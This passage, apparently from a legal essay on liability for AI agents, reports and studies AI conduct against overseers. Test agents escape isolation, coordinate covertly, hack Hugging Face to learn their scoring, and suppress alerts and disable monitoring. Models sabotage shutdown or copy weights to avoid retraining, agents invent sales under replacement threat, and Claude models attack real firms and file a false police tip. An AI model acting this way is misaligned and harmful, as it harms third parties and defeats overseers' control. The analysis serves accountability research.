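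The case doesn't show that a conviction in 2021 would have worked better. Boeing had been convicted in 1989 after an employee illegally obtained military planning documents, and it signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2006 over another employee's procurement fraud. It offended again after both. Boeing has more than 150,000 employees, so some further offence was likely under almost any policy. A monitor might have noticed the problems with manufacturing records sooner, or might have spent three years studying the technical pilots while the factory's problems got worse.

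Cruise offers even less evidence about the effects of deferred prosecution. It had lost its permits, its leaders and its driverless service long before it signed the agreement. It then left the business, so nobody can tell whether its compliance programme would have produced honest reports after another serious crash.

Both cases are also well known because they went badly, and a company that kept to its agreement would have attracted much less attention. Boeing's latest agreement runs until May 2027. If the company avoids another scandal until then, the reason could be its required safety spending, the new bonuses, a new chief executive or the FAA's inspectors, and it will be very difficult to separate their effects.

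## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and who could be held responsible

Prosecutors charged Boeing and Cruise over what employees had told a safety regulator. In 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, so any legal responsibility must fall on the people and companies that trained the agents and ran the tests.

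### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, in an environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. It also switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use, to see what the models could do without them. Some of the agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and copied some of its private code. According to OpenAI, it linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

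OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. They still tried to get a passing score, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that this was outside their task, but thought it would help the group. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. They relied on AI models to read most of the records, so their counts are approximate.

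### Why deleting one agent would have changed little

About ten hours after an agent started the message board, another agent arrived with the same task. The first agent gave the newcomer a file of everything it had learned. The first agent was running out of computing budget and the newcomer had more, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

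The successor became an important organiser, but METR estimates that it gave out only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell to about 5% as other organisers took over. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. If OpenAI had deleted any one of them, hundreds of others would have carried on with the same notes.

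Threatening to delete the agents might not have worked either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Organisers looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take these risks, much as a dishonest manager might choose an employee who is about to retire.

Losing many agents at once did seem to slow the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. METR could not find out why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although the agents may also have been discouraged because they had learned little about the scoring there. Some agents were still getting into Hugging Face's code on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had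 left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had already tried to fix the test environment before the attack. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to agents using a shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity brought the service down, OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to leave messages and reach the internet.

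This is a problem for any simple version of the argument from replaceability, because OpenAI had changed the system and the misconduct still came back. The repair closed particular routes to misconduct but left agents with impossible tasks and a reason to cheat. Similarly, if the insurer locked the cabinet of signature forms but kept the quota, the reason to cheat would remain.

### What computer crime law requires

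The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. The agents are not legal persons, so they cannot commit the crime. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to enter Hugging Face's computers.

Respondeat superior does not solve this, because it requires a guilty employee. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have made a bad decision, but they did not know that agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later.

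Collective knowledge comes closer to establishing intent. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Other staff saw a message board in late June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp its significance. A jury following the Bank of New England case might combine what these people knew and conclude that OpenAI knew its agents could escape. But that would still not show that OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face.

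Applying Bant's method means looking for OpenAI's intentions in how it ran its tests. OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards, and it restarted the tests after two days of repairs. But it also tried to stop the agents from getting out, which makes it hard to argue that it intended them to. Its conduct looks careless, or at worst reckless, which is not enough for the main hacking offences.

### What a victim could claim

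Negligence or recklessness by the company might be enough for some civil claims. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI owed a duty of care to anyone whose computers its agents might reach, and that an escape was foreseeable after what OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

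OpenAI would have several defenses. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software. American courts generally do not let claimants use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from making improvements. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly the cost of investigating and rebuilding, and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. The hacking statute lets some victims sue, but not over negligent software design.

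Hugging Face did not sue, so no court has ruled on these arguments. The right to sue deters a company only if victims are likely to use it. Companies in the same industry may prefer to cooperate, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did during the investigation, and that leaves enforcement to the state.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The BBC reported that this appeared to be the first suit by an American state over the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

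Bonta makes two main claims, neither of which depends on finding a person who intended the attack. The first is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which roughly means that its activities unreasonably endanger the community. If a court agrees, it can order OpenAI to remove the danger. The second is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring.

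In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. On this account, OpenAI caused the harm and the agents were simply its instruments, much as the Supreme Court described the railway's employees in 1909.

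The deception claim resembles the cases against Boeing and Cruise, because it concerns what people at the company said. It may be easier to prove than the nuisance claim, since a court can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. The nuisance claim deals more directly with the dangerous tests, but to win it the state will probably have to show a continuing danger to the public. The attack on Hugging Face was over by November and mainly harmed one company, which may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of refusing to give his office details of all these incidents, so it is hard to tell how many were serious.

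*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the investigations the company had published and its new safeguards. His complaint about fairness has some merit, because Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. But it does not help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because if every major lab knew that agents behave like this, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. Courts also do not always accept an industry's usual precautions as adequate. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios, although hardly any of its competitors carried them.

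Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The order could matter most, and could require better isolation or outside checks, although a judge would need expert help to decide what makes a test safe. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000. Counting every customer whom OpenAI misled would produce a far larger total. The profits would be difficult to calculate because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never sold.

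### Suits against the company and its chief executive

California is suing OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business, as well as up to 100 unnamed defendants whom it could identify later. It has not named any employee or executive. Florida's Attorney General, by contrast, wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable alongside the company. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, before the attack, concerns the safety of ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, and the state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

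Naming Altman makes some sense under the argument from replaceability, because a chief executive can change how much a company spends on safety. But Florida would have to connect him to the harm. In the Hugging Face case, the decisions closest to the attack seem to have been technical ones about alerts and credentials. A chief executive might never have heard of them, so a claim against Altman would have to concern the priorities he set.

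Other states have asked for information, including Pennsylvania, which has joined a coalition that accuses OpenAI of failing to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, while OpenAI says it used the model only internally. The difference could matter in court because many consumer protection and product liability claims are about things a company sells, and someone whose computer was attacked by an unreleased model is not a customer.

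### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. A later search found a fourth, from January. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

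In one of these cases the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. All four eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but none stopped for that reason. The runs had the same model, task and faulty environment, and they did the same thing without any contact with one another. In that respect they are better evidence of replaceability than the Hugging Face attack. But four runs is a small sample, and others in the same test may have left the company alone.

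In another case, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same attack, it usually continued. If a court could judge each instance separately, it might praise the one that stopped and condemn one that continued, although both were the same model.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems then installed. In a simulation of this test that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Replacing the model therefore made harmful actions much less frequent, but a 30% rate would still be alarming in an employee. The newer models did harm only after saying, correctly, that they thought they were in a simulation, so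 they might behave better in a real environment.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. The first explanation suggests that Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests, were both responsible. The second suggests that only Anthropic was, because it trained the models. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but a court could still divide the blame.

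When Anthropic calls a model reckless, it is describing the model's behaviour, but a court would ask whether people at the company knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Anthropic has a better defence than OpenAI here, because it says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. Anthropic might still have been negligent in not checking.

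Responsibility is harder to assign when an organisation other than the developer runs the model. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute could blame Anthropic for the model's behaviour, but Anthropic could respond that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

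### A false tip to the police

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, another of Anthropic's models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of them had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had barred it from logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not from submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

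The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. But US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Unlike Cruise's crash report, the tip had no human author. False reporting is normally a crime only if someone knows that the information is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. If the same test had produced a hundred convincing tips and sent detectives after innocent people, the harm would have been much worse, but still nobody would have knowingly made a false report. The law could more easily apply to any decision by people at Anthropic to keep the tip secret after they found it.

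### What the companies changed

Both companies acted on individual runs and models, but most of their changes were to the systems around them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts** | | |
| Runs | Stopped the active tests | Paused its cybersecurity tests |
| Models | Shut down the research model and its relatives | Newer models did less harm in simulations |
| **System** | | |
| Test environment | Stronger isolation, and the test disabled | Stronger isolation, clearer limits and rules for outside testers |
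| Internet access | Only approved connections | No live access in internal tests |
| Monitoring | Alerts within 30 minutes, then a pause if the concern remains | A live monitor that blocks escapes and ends the task |
| Training | More training against harmful actions | Repair of tasks that reward cheating |
| Releases | Slower or more limited for some models | Slower or more limited for some models |

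Shutting down OpenAI's research model may have removed an unusually dangerous component. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and it did most of the damage. But retiring it would not have been enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. In early results, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level, so the deployer's choice of set-up apparently mattered a great deal.

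Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports an experiment on training. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it misbehaved more than the same model had before this training. The experiment tests the incentives behind misconduct more directly than any evidence available from Wells Fargo or Boeing, because the researchers could compare the model with its original version after changing only what it learned to do for a reward. It does not prove that flawed training caused the real incidents, but it makes that explanation more likely.

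Some of the new rules deal with the same weakness. Anthropic now wants outside testers to confirm that a task is possible before giving it to an agent, since agents with impossible tasks often look for ways around the limits. It also wants instructions to forbid internet use rather than state that the agent has no access, so that an agent that finds an open connection can tell that it must not use it.

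Monitoring may be less dependable for AI agents than for human employees. Anthropic found that its live monitors would have caught the behaviour in its main incidents. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Human employees sometimes deceive auditors too, but an insurer rarely has to worry that an employee will disable a company's entire audit system.

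The companies made most of these changes before California sued, and publicity may have prompted them more than fear of punishment did. Some were temporary. Anthropic has resumed its cybersecurity tests and most of the training it had paused, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company is stopping development. If a competitor moved ahead and the safeguards began to look expensive, a court order could keep them in place. Lawmakers could create new offences or liability rules for such cases, but for now California has to rely on laws against nuisances and deceptive business practices.

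## Whether an AI agent can itself be sanctioned

California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face because it needed a person or a company to sue. An AI agent has no legal existence of its own, but legislatures could give it one, as they did for companies. A court would then have to decide whether to punish one instance, the model that instance ran on, the group of agents it worked with, or every agent the company had running.

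### A crime on the home router

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer from an AI agent, a future version of Claude, to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on an OpenAI model and work with a cluster of small, cheap agents running Qwen, a Chinese open-source model. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the household's traffic has been passing through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. One or more AI agents had used default passwords to get in.

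By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. The records show that something calling itself a particular build of Claude approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it. The Qwen agents had also consulted an outside mapping service, whose operator claims that its AI agents only pass on what users supply.

An investigator could try to find out which people the agents were working for. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity, a reliable link between an AI agent's act and its human principal, the person on whose behalf it acted. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Thick identity goes further and requires the law to pick out a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals that a court can punish or reward directly.

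Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to sanction both AI agents and the people or companies behind them. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart, the one person who knew the plan and could easily have stopped it would go unpunished. An AI agent also makes many decisions that its user never sees, and checking all of them would defeat the purpose of using it. If a householder taps "yes" to a faster connection and the agent commits a break-in to get it, fining the householder would deter very little, because the householder could hardly have prevented the break-in.

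This argument is weaker when the principal is a company. A deployer can rewrite its agent's instructions and a developer can retrain the model, whereas Walmart cannot change a murderer's character. These measures will not always succeed, so the case for sanctioning agents concerns the harm that neither the deployer nor the developer could prevent with reasonable effort.

A court sanctioning an AI agent would also have to decide which agents to treat as a single unit. Suppose one of two identical twins always gets the blame for what the other does. If the guilty twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister will not deter her, so a court should treat the twins as separate. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, one can take every punishment while the other keeps the money, so the court should punish them together. To apply this to AI agents, a court would have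 to know which of them share goals.

### One copy, one model or the whole fleet

An instance is the easiest unit to describe, because it has one set of instructions and one record of what it did. But it may last only seconds, and its copies may continue towards the same goal. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when its instructions were to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when they were told that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that losing one copy among thousands might have little effect on a model's behaviour. However, the tests date from 2025, and an effect that depends on a few words of instruction is weak evidence that a model has a settled sense of self.

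A whole model version is easier to find again, since every instance uses the same weights. But its instances can have conflicting tasks. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Nobody can say in advance whether they would cooperate or compete for the same travel budget. Punishing the version would also affect thousands of users whose instances had done nothing wrong.

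A group of cooperating agents is closer to what caused the harm on the router. But the group may include models from several companies and may have broken up before anyone investigates, and observers can only infer from behaviour whether its members shared a goal. A company's fleet is easy to define because it includes every agent the company runs. If a court shut down the insurer's whole fleet, that would stop the false policies, but also claims handling and everything else the agents did. The insurer would bear the loss, so this would in effect be an entity sanction.

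Sanctioning a larger unit makes it harder for the company to escape the sanction by starting a replacement, but more of the burden then falls on people and companies rather than on the agent that misbehaved.

### Testing the possible sanctions

Deleting an instance stops that run until the deployer starts another. It is less clear whether the threat of deletion deters misconduct. A model that sabotages its own shutdown behaves as if shutdown matters, so the threat of shutdown could in principle be used to steer it. But o3 reacted to the prospect of shutdown by disabling the switch. The tests gave it no chance to avoid shutdown by behaving well, so they do not show how a model would respond to a rule that gave it that chance. Still, a threat of deletion gives an agent a reason to hide misconduct as well as to avoid it. The two simulated coffee roasters invented their sales while threatened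 with replacement.

Retraining changes the weights, so it can change how every later copy behaves. It is the most thorough of these measures, but it repairs the agent rather than deterring it. A deterred clerk still sees the gain from forging but decides the risk is too great, whereas successful retraining removes the tendency to forge. Retraining can also teach too narrow a lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare a model to a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room that concludes the bedroom is allowed. They also cite experiments Anthropic published in 2024 in which a model tried to copy its own weights elsewhere to protect its goals from retraining.

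If the developer controls the only copies of a model version, withdrawing it incapacitates every instance at once. A developer cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The threat of withdrawal may deter the developer, which would lose sales, but developers have reasons to make withdrawal less threatening to the model. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of models it retires, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. A law meant to make models fear withdrawal would work against that policy.

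Taking an agent's money, or its access to the chips it runs on, limits what it can do next. Money can also compensate the victim, which none of the other sanctions can do. The loss can deter the agent only if it knows about the rule and will need the money later. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch language models adjust their choices. Like surveys that ask managers about imaginary crimes, it shows how a model responds to a penalty it has just read about, but not what it would do on a long task where the penalty is remote. A more basic problem is that if a court takes the $500 budget the insurer gave its sales agent, the insurer can put in another $500.

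| Sanction | Deters the agent | Incapacitates | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an instance | Uncertain, and may encourage hiding | Until the deployer starts another | No |
| Retraining | No | If it removes the harmful tendency | The fault, in later copies |
| Withdrawing a version | Uncertain, but may deter the developer | Unless others hold the weights | No |
| Taking money | If the agent knows the rule and needs the money | Until someone replaces it | The victim's loss |
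| Cutting off computing | If the agent knows the rule and has unfinished work | While every supplier cooperates | No |

Most of these measures depend on a company to carry them out or leave them in place. In practice, a court order against an instance would be an order to its deployer.

### Responsibility without punishment

People in organisations also respond to being put in charge of something, even when nobody threatens them, and there is now some evidence that AI agents do too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how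 much of one goal to give up for the other.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, and each programmer wrote one part of the program. Averaged over five Claude models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's, or roughly 7 more of the 28 sick patients in the test. The gap was 59 points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

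The records suggest two reasons for the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it would let people die. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it resembles the insurer's ten-minute rule, where each employee assumed that another was checking.

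Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the teams. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work. It worked better when the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for making sure the whole program was safe and able to change anyone's code. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, but the results were uneven for two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements, and raised the share by 32 points.

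In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and the remedies ranked much the same, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The experiments used only Claude models, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic. The measure of safety counts only the cases caught, and a team that missed more cases saved money, which was one of its goals.

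Nobody threatened the safety lead. The duty came with the role, just as John Park's duty to keep the warehouse clean came with being president of Acme Markets. A new instance given the same role would take on the same duty, so replacing instances would not weaken the arrangement. But the experimenters decided that each team would have a safety lead. An insurer that profits from false policies might never appoint one, and a law requiring it to do so would place the obligation on the insurer.

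### The case for convicting an AI system

Some scholars would go further and let courts convict the AI system. In 2015 artists gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market, and a Swiss gallery exhibited what it bought, including Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and the goods, and eventually returned everything except the Ecstasy.

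Abbott and Sarch use this case to introduce a harder one in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms. It learns to use cheaper websites and to count more things as necessities, and then buys Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call this a Hard AI Crime, because a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person acted with a guilty mind. The attack on Hugging Face may be another example.

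They see two possible benefits in convicting the AI system. A conviction would publicly condemn the harm, which matters to victims when there is nobody else to condemn. It could also deter people, most likely owners and developers. If a court might order a system destroyed after it cost millions to build, its owner has a reason to supervise it more carefully.

Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that a machine has no mind to be guilty by pointing out that the criminal law already punishes companies, attributes employees' states of mind to them, and has some offences that need no guilty mind. They argue that legal guilt can differ from moral guilt because it depends partly on how institutions are designed, and they do not claim that AI systems are morally responsible.

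According to Abbott and Sarch, Gabriel Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between criminal liability for companies and for AI systems, and Ying Hu argues that a robot's moral algorithms work like a company's internal decision structure. Peter French based his claim that a company can have intentions on this structure.

The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez have argued against using companies as a model for AI. For deterrence, it is particularly important that a company's decision structure is made up of people who can understand a rule, who lose something when a court fines the company, and who can change what it does. An AI system's algorithms contain nobody who loses anything. Under French's theory, such a system might still have intentions, but the theory would not explain why a fine should change them.

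Abbott and Sarch conclude that the law should not punish AI systems. They think punishment would cause conceptual confusion, send the wrong message, harm innocent people connected with the system, and encourage claims that anything the law can punish must also have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and wider civil liability.

Replaceability is another reason to agree. Losing a one-off machine could cost its owner a great deal, but a company that rents its model could have an identical agent running almost immediately.

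### Duties without legal personhood

A legislature could also give AI agents legal duties without treating them as persons who can own property or stand trial. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI*. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, such as the core of criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them to. The aim is to prevent anyone from having agents that would commit crimes on command. Such refusals matter most in government, where officials who refuse unlawful orders are one protection against abuse of power.

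A duty of this kind would help courts as well as developers. If an agent invented customers, a court could say that the agent had breached its duty, and legislators could then decide what the consequences for the insurer should be.

The proposal also makes replaceability useful. If a model reliably refuses to forge, every copy of it will refuse, so replacing one instance with another preserves good behaviour as it now preserves bad. Claude's refusal of the sham coffee trades in every run is a small example. But a duty without a sanction depends entirely on training, which sometimes fails, and on the deployer choosing a model trained to follow the law. A company that wanted forgeries could rent a different model. So someone would have to ban the use of agents that do not follow the law, at least in the riskiest settings, and enforce that ban against people and companies.

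*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2025) generalizes this idea. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. For example, an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or be able to make contracts without anyone settling whether it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the arrest of ships. When a ship causes harm, its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets the victim sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can sell the ship and pay the victim from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then caused harm, a court could seize its working capital or "arrest"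 its software.

The comparison with a ship works for an agent's money but much less well for its software. A ship is valuable, exists in only one place and cannot sail while a court holds it. A court that seizes one copy of a program may leave others running, and it might find no buyer for something anyone can download. But if an agent has no living owner, there is nobody else to pursue, so seizing its money is better than nothing.

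### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues want to give the court something to seize in every case. They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. Suppose the insurer's owners set one up to sell policies. It would work in the following steps:

1. **Registration.** The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. Any later change of ownership takes effect only when it is publicly recorded.
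2. **The key.** The A-corp receives a secret digital key, which works like a signature that nobody else can forge. The owners give it to an AI agent that acts as manager.
3. **Permissions.** The manager issues limited certificates to other agents. One may read customer records but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
4. **Checking.** A bank or customer dealing with one of these agents checks its certificate against a public register, which takes a fraction of a second. An act without a valid certificate has no legal effect as an act of the A-corp.
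5. **Liability.** The A-corp answers for everything done with its certificates. It cannot argue that a junior agent exceeded its orders, because the law does not recognise the junior agent at all.
6. **Sanctions.** If the agents invent customers, the victims sue the A-corp, and the court takes the money that pays for its computing and everything else it does.

The first four steps provide thin identity. If every agent in the router story had carried a certificate, investigators could have traced the route's approval to an A-corp and then to its owners, even though the agents were gone.

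Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone working out which agents share goals. To pursue any goal, an agent needs computing power and usually money, and the A-corp holds both. If a manager gave full control to an agent with different goals, that agent would soon spend the money on its own goals, and the manager would have no legal way to get it back. The manager therefore has a reason to share full control only with agents whose goals match its own. The copy of Claude with the Istanbul booking might let the Copenhagen copy compare taxi prices, and trust it with more once it had proved cooperative.

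Managers will make mistakes, but Arbel and colleagues expect competition to remove badly run A-corps. One whose agents work against one another will waste its money and close. The survivors should act as units with consistent goals, and they will take care to avoid damages because paying damages leaves less to spend on those goals. This is a claim about behaviour, so it doesn't require agents to fear or enjoy anything.

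Arbel and colleagues do not think people will adopt A-corps widely enough by choice. A pedestrian hit by an automated car had no chance to check its certificate, and buyers of illegal goods prefer not to check. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to operate through A-corps, and require businesses to check that agents comply. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

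Even a requirement would not cover every case. The agents in the router story got into the defence contractor's network because it accepted default passwords, and a contractor that careless would not have required a certificate either. Suppliers of computing power could refuse to serve unregistered agents, which would help with agents that need to buy it but not with those that run on their owners' machines.

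### When the shell is the replaceable part

An A-corp solves little if its owners can discard it as easily as the insurer could discard an underfunded subsidiary. Suppose the owners run the $10 million practice from the earlier example through an A-corp that holds $100,000, withdraw the profits as they arrive, and register a new A-corp whenever a court takes the old one's assets. They expect to lose only $20,000 a year. The A-corp would have to hold more than $50 million for the risk of losing its assets to deter them on its own, and that requirement would rule out nearly every honest small business.

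Arbel and colleagues deal with this briefly. They expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage people from creating too many, and note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But a dishonest owner needs only one A-corp at a time, just as Pfizer needed only one subsidiary to take a conviction. They also say they will answer the worry about criminals who switch identities to avoid liability, but the final part of their article responds to other objections.

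Their better answer relies on existing law. Courts can make owners pay personally if they underfunded a company, mixed its assets with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Courts can also recover money that owners moved to keep it from creditors, and owning a company does not protect people who order it to commit a crime. These rules would probably catch the owners in the example if prosecutors could prove what they knew. They are less likely to catch an owner who sets an impossible target, never mentions fraud and withdraws ordinary dividends.

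Arbel and colleagues would still give owners limited liability, so they would normally risk only what they put into the A-corp. They argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm is pointless. Yet owners choose how much to spend on prevention, and the pollution data on subsidiaries suggest they spend less when the law protects them. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed the need for it.

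The agents may also have little reason to protect the A-corp's assets. An agent told to sell forty policies by Friday needs enough computing power to last until Friday. Losing the A-corp's money next year would not affect that task, so the threat of losing it might not change what the agent does. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which suggests that an agent's goals may not depend at all on the money a court could take.

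Arbel and colleagues reply that agents with longer tasks will need resources for longer, and that competition will favour agents whose goals are tied to the survival of their A-corp. They concede that owners could take all the assets out as dividends and close the A-corp. To address this, they suggest owners might pay successful agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. This could make agents value the assets, but owners would have to fund goals they do not share and may not understand.

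Competition does not necessarily favour law-abiding A-corps either. It removes A-corps that run out of money, and fraud can be profitable. If being caught always closed an A-corp, a 20% annual chance of detection would close nearly half of the fraudulent ones within three years. But their owners would have collected the profits in the meantime and could use them to start new A-corps, so the fraud could continue even after all the original ones had closed.

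Critics also worry about what AI agents might do with property. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime and to move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents will acquire resources anyway, and that a court can find and confiscate resources held by a registered company. They think countries could respond to weak rules abroad by denying foreign A-corps access to important markets and computing power. Their argument depends on registered accounts being more attractive than hidden ones, which will not be true for agents or owners with something to hide.

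### A Roman precedent and an Argentine bill

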